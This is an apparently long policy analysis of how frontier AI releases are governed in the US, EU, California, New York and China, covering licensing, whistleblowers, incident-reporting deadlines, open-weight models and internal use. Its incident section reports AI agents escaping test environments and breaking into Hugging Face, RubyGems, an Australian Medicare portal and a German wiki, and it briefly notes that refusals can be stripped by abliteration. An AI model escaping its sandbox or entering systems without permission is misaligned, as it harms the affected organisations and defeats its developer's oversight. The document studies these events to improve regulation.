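Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. He reasons that a licensing authority sets the standards a product must meet and decides who may have it early and when the public may have it. The administration has done all of this since June. Conner gives little weight to the word "voluntary" because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) added that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

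The president's opponents make this complaint, and so does a think tank on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime and notes that its author predicted this when the president signed the order.

Conner's description fits June and July better than the official one. A company that refuses a request can't know whether a directive will follow, and a few weeks without its best product could ruin a developer about to sell shares to the public. The White House's denial does have some basis, since no US statute requires a licence to release a model and OpenAI's restricted period lasted only 12 days. It is harder to tell whether Conner's description still fits, because that depends on a framework outsiders can't read.

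The letter's legal basis is weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

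An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have controlled the model's answers instead, since users do receive those. But the letter didn't mention particular answers, and under the department's guidance, answers the model might give in the future don't count as released.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. A few days before the letter, J. Benton Heath had predicted in Just Security that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute. He may be right about a permanent system, but 18 days gives a court little time. The government can therefore use a legally doubtful power long enough to change a company's behaviour, then drop it before a judge rules.

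Many of the critics do want the government to have such a power, so the dispute is largely about procedure. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) proposes keeping the structure of the June order but making it compulsory. The draft Senate bill mentioned earlier would also let the federal government block unsafe models.

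### Who can say no inside the company

Since developers usually make the first decision, it matters whether anyone on the inside can resist a launch that the sales department wants.

The EU Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees the whole process. Executives are responsible for the risks and manage them day to day. At least one senior executive, who cannot also run research or product development, supports and monitors that work. Internal auditors or outside reviewers check that the process is adequate. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

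At the company with the biology model, the head of product therefore couldn't also be the executive who monitors whether the filter is good enough. But the EU Code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. The state laws are even looser. They require a large developer to describe its internal governance, and it could comply by writing that the chief executive decides alone after hearing from the safety team.

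Employees who disagree with a release decision can go to the authorities, but their protection depends on where they work. In CSIS's comparison, most frameworks protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul Commitments do not.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. These rules would not protect a salesperson who learned that the company had hidden a bad test result. California's general whistleblower law would protect a report that the company had broken the law, but the state sets no safety standard for models, so a dangerous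 release may be legal.

New York's general labour law already protects all employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The gap there is therefore smaller than it looks, and the salesperson might be better off in New York than in California.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and if someone suffers after reporting, the employer must prove that the report wasn't the reason. Signatories of the EU Code promise to remind staff every year of their whistleblower policy. China's interim measures let users report a service to the authorities but don't protect a provider's staff.

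Anthropic has an unusual check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026). They therefore have no shares of their own to lose money on if they replace directors who approve a reckless launch. Apart from approving certain risk reports, they have no obvious way to stop a particular release. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

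The trust protects safety decisions from shareholders who want quick profits. It doesn't make the company answerable to the public, because no outsider chooses the trustees, and amendments can change the trust's powers.

### How legitimate the four arrangements are

The table applies the working definition of a legitimate process given at the start.

| | Accountable decision-maker | Public rules | Reasons | Challenge by others |
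|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws | No, company executives | Yes, but each company writes its own | Summaries of risk assessments | None before release |
| EU | Partly: the company decides and the Commission supervises | Yes | Full argument to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public | Complaints from businesses that use the model, alerts from scientists |
| US federal practice | Yes, an elected president's officials | No | Letters that the government has not published | Lawsuits on narrow grounds |
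| China | Officials who answer to the Communist Party, not to voters | Mostly | The public sees a list of accepted services | Weak |

The EU comes closest to meeting the definition, although the public can't read the argument that matters most. American federal practice has the most democratic decision-makers but the least visible rules, so a start-up in San Francisco may not be able to find out what its government expects. In China, a provider can look up how many questions its model will be tested on. Such clear rules let companies plan, but they don't make the Chinese system legitimate, since much of what they enforce is political censorship.

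The most common objection to leaving the decision with developers is that nobody elected them. The executives who launch the biology model choose a level of risk for billions of people who will never use it. Defenders can answer that elected legislatures chose this arrangement, that developers know their models best, and that companies launch most products without asking anyone. These arguments are persuasive for ordinary software, but much less so for a pathogen. Customers bear most of the harm from ordinary software and can sue for it, whereas a pathogen's victims would mostly not be customers, and no company could pay for the damage.

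Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, suggests dividing authority between developers and the organizations that use their models. Wang thinks developers have a good claim to control the release of dangerous capabilities, but warns of "authority without consequence" if they also control how others use a model. Wang would give a bank or hospital the final say over any AI agent's action it has to answer for. This works well for loan approvals, because the bank knows its customers and pays for its mistakes. It doesn't help decide whether to launch the biology model, because no single customer would bear the consequences.

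Government discretion has a different weakness, because officials who follow no published rules can favour their friends. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the other party's. The James Madison Institute describes no actual case either, but fears that officials who can hold up a company's revenue will demand concessions, including limits on speech.

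The usual argument for secrecy is that a public benchmark would show adversaries which abilities the government worries about, and might let developers train for the test. This justifies classifying the test questions, but not hiding who decides, what kind of evidence they need, how long a restriction can last or where a company can appeal, because publishing those details wouldn't help hackers.

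People in poorer countries have the least say under any of these systems. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code, California's legislature wrote SB 53, and the network that works on evaluation methods has only one African member, Kenya. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy examines what American control over releases means for other countries' access and independence. Under the June directive, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it the same evening as everyone else, with no notice and nobody to complain to. Even in Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

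One reply is that the binding rules mostly burden American and European companies, while the safeguards protect people everywhere. For example, a filter that stops a terrorist from making a pathogen protects people in Lagos as much as people in London. Several developing countries have also endorsed the general approach. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya and South Africa signed the September call.

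Countries that only sign a finished text have a much smaller role than those that write it, however, and the difference can affect safety. For example, evaluators who speak Swahili or Hausa are the most likely to notice when a biology filter fails in those languages. Countries that do not help write the text also have no influence over which hospitals, banks and power companies count as trusted partners. Trusted partners get to repair their systems before a model with Mythos's hacking skills becomes widely available.

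## What happens after release: monitoring, incident reports and recall

The test results behind a release decision go out of date quickly. Once the biology model is on sale, far more people try to break it than the company could hire as testers, other businesses connect it to new tools, and the company keeps updating it. The claim that experts need 40 hours to get past the filter may no longer be true a month after launch.

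Most frameworks, including the Hiroshima code, the Seoul Commitments and South Korea's law, therefore treat safeguards as a continuing duty. The EU Code goes into the most detail. Besides the user reports, rewards and searches mentioned earlier, it suggests that signatories track customers who break the terms of use and analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy.

### When the case for release stops holding

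Suppose that a month after launch, somebody publishes a prompt that gets past a model's biology filter in ten minutes, and that the company had listed this in its Model Report as a condition under which its argument for release would fail. The EU Code then requires the company to update the report, normally after a full new risk assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company can't carry on as before while it updates the report.

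The justification may also weaken if the model gains new abilities or tools, if customers start using it in a new way, or if better test methods show that the old results were wrong. A serious incident or near miss can weaken it too, even if it involved only a similar model, so a company may have to reassess its own product after a competitor's model fails.

The weak point is that the company has no fixed deadline for updating the report after an event outside its control, so the ten-minute trick could circulate for weeks before the AI Office reads about it.

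Under the American state laws, the company has to reassess the model or fix the filter after a jailbreak only if its own policy requires it. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not normally a reportable incident, so the company doesn't have to tell state officials about it.

### Reporting deadlines

The table lists the EU and Californian deadlines as Kodama and Chen summarise them, along with the New York and Illinois deadlines, which take effect in January 2027.

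| Rules | What happened | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
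| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable police or public safety authority |

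The deadline for reporting a death is five times as long as the deadline for reporting a disrupted power grid, probably because a failing grid can get worse by the hour, while it often takes time to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

The deadlines in days come from the EU Code. The AI Act only requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It doesn't list theft of model weights. A company that hasn't signed the EU Code, such as Meta, could argue that it doesn't have to report a theft until somebody uses the stolen model to cause harm.

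California defines four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, death or injury after unauthorised access to the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Only deception can count before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it.

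From January, most large developers will have to meet both New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's 15-day deadline, so New York's will matter more. The New York report can be short. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, the form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

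A company that files a European incident report must add detail over time. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list the corrective measures. This detail could help other developers avoid the same mistake if the AI Office passes the lessons on.

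### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company discovers that somebody has copied the biology model's weights. The company has signed the EU Code, and the American laws cover both the company and the model. Nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

Under the EU Code, the company must report the theft to the AI Office by March 6. If it still hasn't resolved the incident, it must send an update by April 3.

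In California, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury, because it isn't a critical safety incident until then. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, so it doesn't require a report before then, even if the thief is dangerous.

The result is probably the same in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, finds that the Illinois definitions closely track those of California and New York. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader, and listed theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments then brought the act closer to California's law.

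Now suppose the company learns on March 20 that the thief has used the model in an attack that injured several people. Reports are due in New York and Illinois by March 23 and in California by April 4. But officials have lost almost three weeks in which they could have warned hospitals and asked DNA suppliers to check their orders more carefully.

A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, which is a good reason to leave out failed break-ins. It is a weak reason to leave out the theft of a frontier model, which should be rare, so the EU rule seems clearly better here. New York may be able to improve its rule without a new law, since the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

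### Penalties and recall

A company that hides the theft faces a much larger maximum fine in the EU than in California. The EU can fine it up to 3 percent of its annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. California can fine the same company up to $1 million per violation, or 0.002 percent of its revenue.

Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the governor's amendments cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

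California's law also has a gap for smaller companies. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty for not reporting them applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

In serious cases, the EU's AI Office can have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and this power may matter more than the EU's fines. None of the state laws allows this, though a state could fine a company for hiding an incident. The federal government came close to a recall in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, but it relied on a law written for another purpose.

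Europe's procedure is slower and gives companies more protection. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about whether a company is meeting its duties. If these fail, it can use its formal powers. A regulation in force since August 10 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) sets out how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company facing a fine can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

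These protections are suited to a dispute over a missing document. A model that is helping people make pathogens would be much harder to handle, because the Commission would have to act within hours and has never ordered a recall of an AI model.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

The reporting rules had their first serious test in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems without permission.

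In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents.

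The victim, Hugging Face, found out separately. According to the German broadcaster DW, it had already announced that an autonomous AI agent was behind the intrusion, and suspected a leading laboratory, before it learned whose agent it was. All the reports in the table go to officials, and none of the deadlines requires a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked, although that organisation needs the information most urgently.

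Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Such cases fit badly into the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53. The law's computing threshold excluded the OpenAI incident. Even without that threshold, an intrusion that injured nobody would be reportable only if it caused a catastrophe or the model had deceived its developer to escape control.

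A third case came to light only because independent security researchers investigated. They reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

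Whether OpenAI should have filed an incident report depends on the disputed facts and on what "serious" means, which the Act leaves somewhat unclear. The developer is the first to judge both. If it decides an incident is too minor to report, the regulator may never review that decision.

OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv reported on September 18 that the company had not told the AI Office about this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. OpenAI most likely filed the report between the two articles. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and The Next Web notes that the EU Code has no obvious deadline for such a case.

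A deadline for these cases would be useful, because developers can learn of a problem without anyone being harmed. It's hard to decide which incidents should count, since agents do unexpected things all the time and most of them don't matter. One workable rule would require a brief report whenever an agent enters or takes over a system that its developer had no permission to use, even if it does no damage. That would cover the German website and Hugging Face cases, but not an agent that only ignored an instruction.

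The longest delay was in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on a site that tracks such cases, lists the breach among OpenAI's incidents.

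None of the rules in the table required anyone to tell Australia. Under the EU Code, a serious breach of a foreign health system might have to be reported within five days, but the report would go to an office in Brussels. California would have required a report only if its law covered the model and the incident met its narrow definition. An Australian official could have learned of the breach last even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

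A 72-hour rule in Australia might not have been enough either, because such deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had not noticed until September what its agent did in June, it could have reported the breach three months after it happened and still met the deadline. Such a deadline also slightly favors companies that don't look for incidents, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. Reporting duties therefore need a separate duty to monitor. The EU Code includes one, but the state laws mostly leave monitoring to each company's policy.

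OpenAI has since become more open. In September it announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing embarrassing cases, but the public heard about many of them several months late.

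### The first test of European enforcement

On August 24, three weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, its AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

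Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to companies in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. These are the parts of the EU Code where a company's practice can most easily fall short of what it has written down.

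Some developers didn't receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Companies have a legal duty to answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, when a spokesman who was asked about OpenAI's agents said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

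Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This suggests that voluntary cooperation has limits even with two companies that signed the EU Code.

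Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, places the requests to the two companies in October. These could be the August requests, made public later, since the topics largely match. But the Commission also asked whether the intrusions had affected any organisations based in the EU, which sounds more like a follow-up.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By then it had held its full powers for four months without opening a formal case over the year's best-known incidents. That is slow compared with Washington, which got two Anthropic models switched off within a few hours. But the companies at least know what the Commission is asking, and they will be able to answer any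 charges before it fines them.

The Commission has also made it easier for others to report problems to it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a separate one for businesses that build on a model. These channels look essential after RubyGems, because the AI Office can't rely on developers to notice every incident or judge it serious enough to report.

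The companies' best defence may be that both intrusions happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, but several legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

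## Downloadable models and models used inside the company

Most frameworks assume that a developer controls its model after release, and that the model poses little danger to outsiders before release. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, as the agents that escaped in 2026 did.

### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

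Suppose the company with the biology model posts the weights for download instead of selling access. Its filter is a separate program on its own servers, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave the filter out. The company can't monitor accounts, because people don't need an account to run a downloaded model. Training built the refusals into the weights, so they come with the download, but a user can remove them by abliteration or with a little extra training on examples of obedient answers. If the company publishes a new version that fixes a flaw, the people it worries about most will keep the old one.

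Even a huge model is easy to copy. Forkast puts the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, at 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and notes that people can run them on machines with no internet connection. Running the model is harder, because holding the weights in fast memory takes about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many could rent it, so a cloud company that checks its customers is one of the few parties that might still notice misuse.

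Some safeguards still work after a model's weights are published because they don't depend on the developer's servers. If the company filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, anyone who downloads the model has to find that material and train the model on it, which takes skill and money. Screening of DNA orders works as well as before. The company can also test the model with its refusals removed before publication, and keep the weights private if the results are bad.

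### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot, illustrates the benefits and limits of filtering. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an earlier government assessment of its predecessor, found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write attack code. The main protection was K3's limited skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

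K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that the release wouldn't advance what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 33.3 percent for K3 and 90.5 percent for a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included.

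The cut therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker with 100 such flaws to exploit would succeed with 81 instead of 90 or 91. The effect may be small partly because Moonshot started from a model that already contained a good deal of hacking knowledge. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training.

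Whether Moonshot met its goal depends on the test. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so K3.1 Pro did not set a record among downloadable models. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. This result deserves more weight because AISI doesn't sell the model and its test covers a whole attack instead of a single step.

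In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, including Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at these attacks, and no directive can recall it.

Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on its own servers on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Such a delay lets outsiders find problems while the company can still withhold the weights, but 12 days is short. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on K3 a week after its launch, before its weights were due, but AISI's results on K3.1 Pro came out on December 8, about a month after the weights.

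Moonshot still deserves credit for giving up some performance and publishing the figures. Its method would be more useful if a developer applied it from the start of training, and to a subject like virology, where a model's ordinary work depends less on the dangerous material. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because a model that can find and fix flaws in code already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

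### What the frameworks require before publication

None of the main frameworks bans open-weight models. The EU Code comes closest to restricting them, because it requires safeguards that suit how a developer releases the model and withstand people who retrain it. The company with the biology model might justify selling access by arguing that experts need 40 hours to get past its filter. It couldn't use that argument if it offered the model for download, because the filter would be gone. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable even after users have removed the model's refusals.

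The text the European Commission published also suggests holding back the weights at first, as Moonshot did. The duty to protect the weights against theft ends once the developer publishes them, which is reasonable because anyone can then download them. Publication can also weaken security at other companies. The duty exempts models less capable than the best downloadable model, so releasing a better one can exempt more of those companies' closed models.

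The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, but BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Developers of those models therefore can't avoid the safety duties by making them free and open-source.

However, the European rules have a gap after a model is published. Removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the original training computation, far below the one-third at which the Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as a provider. The original developer no longer controls the modified copy, and the person who removed the refusals probably has no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office could order the developer to take down its official download page, which would slow new users but not affect existing copies.

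The American state laws treat publishing a model's weights like any other release and include no extra test, even though published weights can't be recalled. California's security provision, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers only "unreleased" weights, so it stops applying once the weights are published.

In China, a company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model must complete the usual filing, but the regulator cannot reach a foreign criminal who runs the same weights at home. The World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues addresses open models more directly. It calls for arrangements that detect their risks promptly, match the response to the severity and trace who is responsible. It also calls for each party's duties to reflect what that party controls. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements in the category that includes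 open-source governance.

A developer can't roll back or shut down a model after publishing it for download. Taken literally, Qiao and colleagues' advice to keep both options available would therefore rule out publishing any model that could cause widespread, hard-to-reverse harm, though their executive summary doesn't draw that conclusion.

In October 2023, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, published clearer guidance on safe deployment. The advice varied with the model's capability and the type of release, from open access to use only inside a company's own products. It recommended that developers of frontier models start with staged or restricted access, and consider open release only after showing that they could manage the risks. The Partnership's 2024 paper on open models also gives tasks to other businesses, such as the sites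 that host models and the companies that adapt them. This division of work makes sense, because a hosting site can remove a version advertised for making weapons even when the original developer can't.

### The case for open release and the case for restricting it

AISI says open weights benefit users by letting them run a model privately, adapt it to specific tasks, collaborate openly and do some kinds of safety research. For example, a hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a researcher can study the inside of a model without needing its developer's permission.

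Open weights also protect users from being cut off by the developer or its government. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. This may be the most persuasive argument for open weights in countries that have no frontier developer and little say in the rules.

Another argument is that a company achieves little by withholding a model if a similar one is already available. If DeepSeek's model really is better than K3.1 Pro at exploiting flaws, withholding K3.1 Pro would hardly have hindered attackers who only needed that skill. This argument holds for a model that trails the best downloadable models in every dangerous ability, but it doesn't justify releasing one that surpasses them, as K3.1 Pro seems to have done on AISI's networks.

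The main argument for restriction is that a company can delay publishing a model's weights but can't undo publication if somebody later finds a dangerous use. Test results are therefore much more important for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, which the company can patch.

Delay can also give defenders time to prepare. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. During that time, trusted partners can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone can search for them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time.

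How much the delay helps depends on the danger. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to repair a good deal of software, because a company can often fix a flaw within days, although many customers will install the fix late. It isn't enough to prepare for a new pathogen. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, and they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval.

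The case for releasing models openly is therefore stronger when the risk is hacking than when it is biology, where defenders can do less with the same information. A reasonable rule would let developers publish most models after a period of hosted access, but require them to hold back any model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen once someone removes its refusals. The rule would work only if Chinese developers also followed it, since they publish most of the strongest open models.

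### Rules for models that never leave the building

Companies often use a model themselves well before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research. The best models at any given time are often internal, and companies increasingly use them to design and train their successors.

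Internal use reduces some dangers and increases others. A few hundred known employees are less likely than millions of strangers to ask for help with a pathogen. But an AI agent that writes a company's code may be able to access the company's training systems, security tools and other models' weights. If the agent misbehaves, it could weaken the safeguards that the company relies on when it later releases a product.

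California has the clearest rules on internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety policy how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models. Kodama and Chen explain that the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

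If OpenAI had used a model like GPT-4 internally for six months under this rule, the state would have received about two summaries before the public heard of the model. Officials could prepare for a new danger, but they could not stop the company from using the model. The public could not get the summaries through public records requests, because the law exempts them. The rule also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover many of this year's Claude models.

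The EU Code sets a higher standard because it requires the risks to be acceptable during a model's "development" and "use" as well as its sale. While building the model, a signatory must run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when more people get access. The signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how it has used the model, including any use in developing or checking other models.

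But that report, like the full risk assessment, is due only around the time the model goes on the market. Unless there is a serious incident or the AI Office asks, it may not learn about six months of internal use until they are over. The EU Code requires more of the company than California does, but California officials learn of the risk sooner.

| | Publishing the weights | Use inside the company |
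|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Allowed if the risk is acceptable with that type of release; security duty then ends | Allowed if the risk is acceptable; full report due only around market release |
| California's SB 53 | Same duties as for any other release | Safety policy must cover it; summaries go to the state about every three months |
| China's interim measures | Apply to public services built on the model | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public |

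Company policies, including the 2025 versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind described earlier, mostly set conditions for release. A company with rules like these couldn't sell a biology model whose filter users can bypass in ten minutes, but it could let its own scientists use the model.

That distinction is sensible for pathogens, provided the company knows its scientists and protects the weights. It works badly for models that are good at hacking or AI research, because they can do damage from inside the company's network. The policies partly account for this. Pistillo quotes thresholds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for models that speed up or automate AI research, a danger that begins with internal use. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for such research is a rare rule that applies on the first day.

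### Whether the AI Act covers a model before it is on the market

The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has created a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers models used inside a company. The companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, when the companies had not yet put those models on the EU market. The AI Office can fine them only if the Act applies to what happened.

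Clear wording in the EU AI Act supports those who think it doesn't apply. As Apollo Research quotes it, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes comments that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made to Euronews. He said that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

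A Commission official gave the opposite view in the same report. The official accepted that the Commission won't enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

The comparison is a reason to regulate such tests, but it doesn't show that the AI Act regulates them. Governments control dangerous viruses through laboratory safety rules, which apply before anyone has a product to sell. The AI Act is mostly a product law, and Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong.

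Pistillo offers a more detailed argument for covering internal use. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to another recital, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. So if a developer builds its model into a coding agent and gives the agent to its own staff, the duties for the model could begin, even if no customer ever sees the agent.

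Companies might claim that the agent falls under the exemption for scientific research, which Pistillo reads narrowly because it covers only models developed and used solely for that purpose. EU chemicals law similarly treats work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research, but trial production in a pilot plant as product development. By analogy, a small experiment in a sealed environment would be exempt, but an agent that helps hundreds of engineers build the next commercial model would not.

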